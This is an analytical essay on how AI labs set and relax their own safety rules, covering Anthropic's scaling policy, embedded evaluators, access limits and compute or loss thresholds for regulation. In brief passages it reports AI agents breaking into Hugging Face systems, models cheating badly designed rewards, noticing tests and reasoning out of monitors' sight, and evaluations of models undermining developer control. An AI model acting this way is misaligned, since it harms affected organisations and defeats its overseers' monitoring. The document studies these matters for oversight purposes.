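Some private safety tools become public. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with in-house methods. Anthropic released the tool Petri less than six weeks after publishing the findings, and said that anyone could use it to recreate the results approximately.

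A company also chooses which of its technical standards to hand over. OpenAI gave the Agentic AI Foundation AGENTS.md, its format for instructing coding agents. The programmer Willison (2025) would have preferred a proper specification for Chat Completions, the format in which software sends requests to OpenAI's models. Other companies had copied that format in dozens of slightly incompatible ways. OpenAI's choice had little to do with safety, but it shows that a company's donations can leave out the standard outsiders most want.

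Labs sometimes have unselfish reasons to withhold a safety tool. Publishing a monitor can help attackers learn how to avoid it, and developers may train models on freely available test questions, even by accident. A lab could still publish a list of its main safety tools and explain why it keeps some of them private. Outsiders could then judge whether those reasons had more to do with security or competition.

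In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its safety work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they can see source code, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. The assessors' job is to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards work, and nobody has yet hired them to assess whether other labs could use those safeguards too.

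## Rules one developer sets on its own

Other developers can ignore a tool that a leading lab publishes. A *unilateral rule* is one that a company adopts for itself or imposes on others without their agreement, and it can affect other developers in two ways. Rivals may copy the company's commitments, or the company may control something others need and require them to accept its terms to get it.

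Copying is hard to prove. When two labs adopt the same practice within weeks of each other, the second may be following the first, or both may be responding to the same accident, law or government request.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls the first route a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them, and that detailed public accounts of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. He also argues that responsible practices attract good staff, which gives rivals a reason to match those practices.

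Amodei is most specific about hiring. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, adopting the practice helps a lab recruit, so the lab doesn't have to act out of generosity. But this can work only for practices that job candidates know and care about. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worries a little that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whatever the company is proud of, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts people.

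Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence on others, though it also works to some extent for a company that is behind. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. That could do a lot of harm, since adding a third racing lab makes catastrophe much more likely in Gan's model, not counting any good the lab's example might do. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead.

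Zvi agrees that both effects exist but thinks the bargain is a poor one. Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and Zvi considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. A company can also set an example from second place, though Anthropic has not always talked as if it believed that. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, which includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place."

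### The first safety policy and its imitators

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then promises, in September 2023. For example, if a model became capable enough at biology to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft, and would pause if that protection wasn't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

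OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's lead.

Anthropic's rivals probably modelled their safety frameworks on its earlier one, but much of their reason for writing them was that governments were asking for them. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write safety frameworks. OpenAI published its framework between the two summits, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the second. California, New York and the EU have since started to require such frameworks by law, so large developers there must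 have one, though they still write it themselves.

Writing a framework in 2023 required little of a developer, because no model had reached the thresholds that would trigger expensive measures. That changed in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the third of its "AI Safety Levels", ASL-3. The main protection against misuse at this level is a set of filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the cost was reasonable and that some other companies have installed similar filters. These filters are better evidence of a race to the top than the frameworks are, although a lab would also want filters so that it could avoid blame for an attack.

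### The promise to pause

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between 2023 and July 2026. The table draws on Williams and Freund and on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception; full testing every six months instead of three |
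| 2.1 | March 2025 | No duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause dropped; regular risk reports added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The company's trust can request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
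| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated AI research |

Many of these changes corrected rules that had proved unworkable or vague, but a company that writes its own rules can also relax them when it is convenient. Version 2.2 took effect the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3, and it reduced what ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting around the filters, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may well be right, but Anthropic did not need approval from anyone outside the company to make the change.

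Anthropic made the largest change on February 24, 2026, when it dropped the promise to pause. It argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

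Anthropic also had practical reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time a longer laboratory trial was finished, more powerful models were available. Some security measures were beyond any single company. The research institute RAND describes its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible." Williams and Freund also mention that a company has little reason to declare that it has crossed a threshold if it must then pause.

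The old promise was weaker than it looked, because from 2024 an exception allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from strong measures, which it could weaken if rivals didn't match them. Under the new policy, they say, it starts from weaker measures and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

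The current version contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay for as long as it takes to show that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay if necessary.
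- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these rules requires a developer to delay when a close rival is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. But developers' leads are usually short, so a close and careless rival may be the most likely case.

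Conditional promises make some sense in theory, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the value of a leader's restraint can depend on how its rival responds. But Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

Anthropic also decides when a model counts as highly capable. One test is whether AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a model doesn't meet this test if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. In early November METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The policy uses a different baseline, so this finding doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised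 a report on where the company stood.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would probably not have kept. They also value the risk reports, which explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead with its models, including some it uses only internally. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now regard any lab's safety commitments as worthless.

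The episode weakens hopes for a race to the top. Rivals copied the framework while it demanded little of them, and Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise before anyone had tested it. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and the others press on, "has not yet arisen." Companies can also copy one another's exceptions. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its own, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's latest change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

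The risk reports may have spread more successfully. By late 2026, Zvi had seen revealing ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally from Google. But California law also requires regular reports on catastrophic risk, so it is again hard to separate imitation from outside pressure.

### Whether companies keep their promises

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed little risk. It then doubled the interval between tests and dropped the numerical margin, which it said nobody yet knew how to measure reliably.

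*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government, most of them in 2023. It applied a detailed scoring guide to what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

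A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. A lab with excellent but secret security would score as badly as a lab with none, so the low marks don't prove that companies broke their promises, but they do show that the public often can't tell. Scores also differed between companies even though all of them had accepted the same commitments at a government's request, which suggests that the shared commitments did not lead companies to act alike, or at least not to disclose the same things.

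Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as binding. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as outsiders competing for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, built the system and ran the comparison itself. Its policy also provides for a yearly outside review, which covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

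### Evaluators inside the labs

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). This could reduce the reliance on self-reporting. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Outlook India reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called the plan a good idea the same day and said OpenAI would do it too.

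OpenAI was clearly responding to Anthropic, but it was also under other pressure. In July its AI agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The White House accord on voluntary audits added to the pressure. Zvi points out that OpenAI cited the accord, but not Altman's promise, when it announced its program in November.

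Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Yet on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, people familiar with the talks told Reuters (The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and one of the sources said Anthropic's talks had progressed by October 8.

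A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. The six METR staff have Anthropic computers and office space, and can use much the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

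OpenAI announced narrower projects on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The next table compares two of them with METR's access at Anthropic, based on Zvi, NDTV, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
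| Planned length | Ongoing, under Amodei's promise | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models and records; approved staff | Selected models and documents; approved staff |
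| Main limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Redactions; staff remarks need confirmation from OpenAI or other evidence | No results about models used only internally |

METR's project at OpenAI covers misbehavior in a single large training run, and a second, broader project is still under discussion. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. Zvi compares this to contract work.

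Zvi welcomes the projects but concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the first job on Amodei's list. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalled colleagues negotiating with outside assessors over small improvements in access, although Altman had promised the assessors much more.

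In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that conversations with staff matter because employees can tell an evaluator what to look for, while documents chosen by the company may not show this. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

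Anthropic has kept its promise more fully, though Zvi thinks neither lab is giving full employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to hide. In an earlier project, separate from the September promise, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing.

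McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second concern is a version of the "safety-capability paradox" that Blomquist and colleagues described, and it would arise even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in secrecy. Outsiders now have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. That is better than having to trust Anthropic's judgment alone, but Anthropic still chooses who reviews the evidence.

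### A six-week delay

On November 30 Anthropic set a more demanding example by postponing the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

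The delay is small compared with the speedup METR found. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as a year ago, it gains an extra year of progress, measured at the old pace, every 12 months. If it stopped all work for six weeks, it would lose about 12 weeks of progress at the old pace, less than a quarter of that gain, and it has postponed only one part of its work.

It is too early to know whether rivals will follow. In Glöckner and colleagues' experiment, people cooperated more when the strong member's contribution was a real sacrifice, which gives some reason for hope. Gan's model is less encouraging, because rivals in it slow down only a little when one lab holds back.

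### Choosing who gets a dangerous model

Anthropic can decide who uses its own models, though it can't make rivals follow its example. In April 2026 it announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to roughly 40 other organizations that maintain important software.

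The partners could use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws, and Anthropic expected them to share what they learned. The company offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software.

Defenders gained time to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The fixes were close to a public good, but access to the model was a club good whose members Anthropic chose.

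Organizations outside the project benefited from fixes to software that they and its members both used, but they couldn't use the model to search their own private code. A small security company had another reason to object, because larger competitors such as Cisco and CrowdStrike were among the partners. Anthropic had strong reasons for limiting access, since a general release would have given the model to attackers too. But those reasons don't explain why a company, rather than a public body that excluded firms could appeal to, should decide who gets access.

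The restriction also cost Anthropic sales. According to Zvi, Amodei counts the delayed release of Mythos among the choices that show the company puts safety ahead of profit. But limiting access to a select group of large customers is good publicity, and a major attack carried out with Mythos would have been very bad for business.

OpenAI had already started a similar program for vetted security workers in February 2026, and it offered them a specialized model a week after Anthropic's announcement. The timing of that offer suggests competition, but both companies had the same problem of how to sell a model that helps attackers as much as defenders. Only the excluded organizations had no choice, and they would have one once another developer offered them an equally capable model, which was unlikely to take long.

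### A customer that refused the terms

The US Defense Department had more choice than most customers. In July 2025 it had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, and early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation also threatened Anthropic's business with defense contractors. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California soon blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

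The department held that the law and elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier should not have a veto. This argument is strongest once the armed forces have come to depend on a product they can't quickly replace. Anthropic held that AI was not yet reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do. A company is normally free to decline work it considers dangerous. The department could have protected its freedom of action by ending the contract and buying from someone else, so the supply-chain label looks more like punishment than caution.

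The Defense Department could turn down Anthropic's rules and find another supplier the same day, which a shop could not do with Visa's. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted the wording about lawful purposes but said the agreement still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It therefore adopted limits close to Anthropic's without insisting on the same contractual right to enforce them.

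Anthropic refused the department's terms in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. It kept a rule on how customers could use its model, even though it risked losing much of its government business, but gave up a rule on how fast it would build the next one. Losing a customer is harmful, but a lab that pauses alone may fall behind in every market at once.

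## Compute standards: who measures and who sets the limit

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to measure AI by training compute, much as tonnes of CFCs were counted under the ozone treaty. A developer can estimate compute before a training run begins, and for years, using more of it reliably produced a more capable model. The link between compute and capability has since weakened, and the companies that would have to obey a limit hold most of the information needed to design a better limit.

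### Counting operations

One way to estimate the compute used in a training run is to work from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter (a number the model uses to process that token). Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per active parameter. That would mean 78 trillion tokens and about 3 × 10^26 operations.

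The other way to measure compute is to start from the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts every AI chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, each of which can theoretically perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 25,000 H100s take about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. With more precise 16-bit arithmetic, they run at half the speed and take 117 days. If a threshold counts both kinds of operation alike, the same chips running for the same time therefore register twice as much compute in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

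People also disagree about which computation to count. Developers first *pretrain* a model to predict text and then improve it, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. This later training can make up for less pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it.

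Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, is harder to account for when measuring compute. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* repeats a report that Anthropic finished Claude 3.5 Opus but never released it, and instead used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Suppose a large model takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and a small model trained on its output takes 3 × 10^25. Each is below a threshold of 10^26, but together they exceed it.

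A model also uses compute when it answers questions, and it often answers better if it can work for longer. This compute doesn't count as training. But reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data also consist largely of a model producing answers, so chips may do nearly the same work in both cases, and the difference is whether anyone later uses the answers to train a model.

### The thresholds in law

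The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add models that used less compute to the category.

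California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data. It places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

Both numbers date from 2023. When the EU was negotiating its law, outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute close to 10^25, so the threshold covered the most capable models of the day and few others. The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed that October. No known model had reached it, so it would apply only to the next generation. Neither number was based on a measured level of danger.

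### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread about the disclosure.

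Nesov replied there with a new guess that the Opus 4 models have 450 billion active parameters and were trained on 60 tokens per active parameter. The rule of thumb then gives 7.3 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the earlier figure. Nesov also pointed out that Anthropic had said "most", so its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26.

Kaplan expects the gap between compute and capability to widen. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run, even if nothing limited the speed of its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. A limit on a company's total research compute could therefore still work after a limit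 on single runs has stopped working.

This episode shows how much a regulator depends on the firm it regulates. In November, a regulator using Nesov's public estimate would have put the Opus 4 models at three times California's threshold. In December, a regulator relying on Anthropic's statement would probably have put them below it. Only Anthropic could have corrected the estimate, and few people can check its statement.

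In this case Anthropic used its information to argue for a stricter rule. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been proposing since June to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs, and that a 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the change might bring more of its models than theirs under the rules.

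David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, criticized the 10^25 threshold in October, when a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." He and McCandlish could both be right. A threshold of 10^26 favors efficient labs, because an efficient lab can build a strong model below it while a less efficient lab exceeds it with a weaker model. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 removes much of that advantage but also covers smaller companies that 10^26 does not.

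A regulator could depend less on companies' own figures by asking for training logs, comparing them with a cloud company's bills, or sending in an inspector. It could also require companies to sign their figures, with penalties for false reporting, since a lab has more reason to be careful with a number in a legal filing than with one in a blog post.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Suppose that each year developers learn to train equally capable models with a sixth of the compute they needed the year before. The last column of the table shows how many H100s could then train such a model in 58 days, at the speed assumed earlier.

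| Time from now | Operations needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 25,000 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,200 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 700 |

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model as capable as one trained at California's compute threshold today could be trained below the EU's lower threshold in about 15 months. At threefold a year, this would take 25 months. To keep covering the same level of capability at the sixfold rate, a regulator would have to cut its threshold by five-sixths every year. Each cut would also extend the rules to far less capable models from less efficient developers.

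The table's figures for small runs may be somewhat optimistic, because some improvements work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* of a method that makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A lab that measures its progress on huge runs can't assume that somebody with 700 chips will get the same gains.

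### Measuring the model instead

OpenAI has proposed a metric that doesn't depend on compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is usually given as a logarithm, also called *pretraining loss*, and a lower loss means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a set loss until they could monitor and understand their models better.

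Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the levels at which OpenAI saw new abilities appear. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps at about 0.91. Major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity came below 0.8. OpenAI expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, OpenAI's loss would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later.

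Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and a useful early warning, but objects to using it as the limit, mainly because it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. The table uses figures reported by 机器之心. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
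| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

A lab could also make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing the last part of pretraining or by testing on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers never see the loss and don't pay for it. To lower its capability score, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching that lie.

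Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward teaches the model to cheat. His evidence for this is thin. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the misbehavior score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, but the largest was also the best at noticing tests, which may have lowered its score. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it, and Kaplan concedes that there is evidence for this too. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic also worries that labs held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

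Kaplan would track loss, general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research together. Using several measures is harder to cheat than using a single number, but someone has to decide what to do when they conflict. Each company also has a commercial stake in which measure is chosen, because a limit on loss first constrains whichever lab relies most on pretraining.

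### Six rules and what an inspector must see

Rules for slowing a lab differ greatly in what an inspector must find out. Gan (2026) compares six of these rules in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The numerical examples come from the AI Futures Project.

| Rule | What the lab must do | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give minimum shares to customers and safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent | How the lab classifies its compute, and the safety research it publishes |
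| Pause, all inference | Use all compute to serve customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Pause with safety | Move capability compute to safety research | That capability research has stopped and the safety compute really does safety research |
| Research-model lag | Do capability research only with older models, such as those of nine months ago | Which model the researchers use |
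| Safety floor | Move some compute from customers to safety research | The same as for compute floors |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a limit, such as 1 percent | The danger itself, as outside assessors judge it |

Three of these rules require an inspector to tell safety research from capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability work, and they would ignore activities that use very little compute. If the distinction proved too hard to make, they would drop the exemptions for safety work and product development. That would make cheating harder, but some of the work the rule is supposed to encourage would then count against a lab's allowance.

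Anthropic has tried such a classification on its own compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that 6 percent of the company's research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. The AI Futures Project's example would require at least 25 percent of all compute, including what serves customers, to go to safety, so the gap was much larger than the difference between the two percentages. But safety research often needs less compute than training does, and Anthropic decided for itself what to count.

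If a pause requires all compute to serve customers, no one has to separate safety work from capability work. But an inspector would still have to check that the lab wasn't saving its models' answers as training data. The research-model lag looks easier to check because a lab can log which model each researcher uses, though the inspector would have to trust the log.

The risk ceiling limits what people actually care about, but it is the hardest limit to check. In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Learning enough to comply would take 17.2 months if all compute went to safety research. The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and Gan allows 12 more before a foreign rival catches up, so the lab has 30 months. It can meet both the ceiling and this deadline only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive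 as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity.

Gan also finds a reason to do safety research first. Because compute quadruples in a year, a lab that delays capability research by a year can then follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Under one such plan, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service. The plan depends on compute growing during the delay.

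### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei proposes a milder form of the research-model lag. Under his plan for a federal law, a developer that trained a significantly stronger model could not use it to improve later models for about 60 to 90 days, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A regulator could extend the period, and safety work would get limited exceptions. The law could also limit capability itself, either by capping the compute used to improve models or by barring developers from exceeding set capability levels without suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the second approach and would let the regulator set the levels.

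Anthropic has adopted a 14-day hold for itself. During the 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. This is about a fifth of the period Amodei wants the law to require and a twentieth of the nine-month lag in the AI Futures Project's example. Anthropic's loss chart shows new internal models in August, September and November 2026. If training finished in those months, a 90-day hold would have kept the August model out of the work on the September one, while a 14-day hold might have made little difference.

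The company has not put a general cap on its research compute. Smaller research runs continued during the six-week delay to its next pretraining run, and they will make up part of the lost time.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the run or will see the new one, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety under the 14-day rule. It still thinks some delay was real, because Anthropic had told investors in its October filing that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month, and a false statement in the filing carries legal risk. METR's team inside Anthropic could probably check both promises, but it can't make the company keep them.

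OpenAI responded with a broader, less detailed proposal for a flexible limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as developers showed that they could handle each level. UA.News points out that OpenAI did not specify a role for government or a penalty for companies that broke the rule.

### Limits between countries

A limit on American labs may not make the world safer if a foreign rival keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that a research-model lag can lower risk for the leading country while raising it for the world. The lag slows development near the end, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly. Amodei's shorter delay is the same kind of rule as the lag, so the finding may apply to it, though Gan didn't model delays of 60 or 90 days.

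If both countries pause, each needs enough time to respond when the other cheats. Gan calls this time the response window. It shrinks during a pause even if both countries obey, because each keeps gaining chips that it could use to catch up faster if it broke the agreement. In the main example, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 5.74 months two years into the pause.

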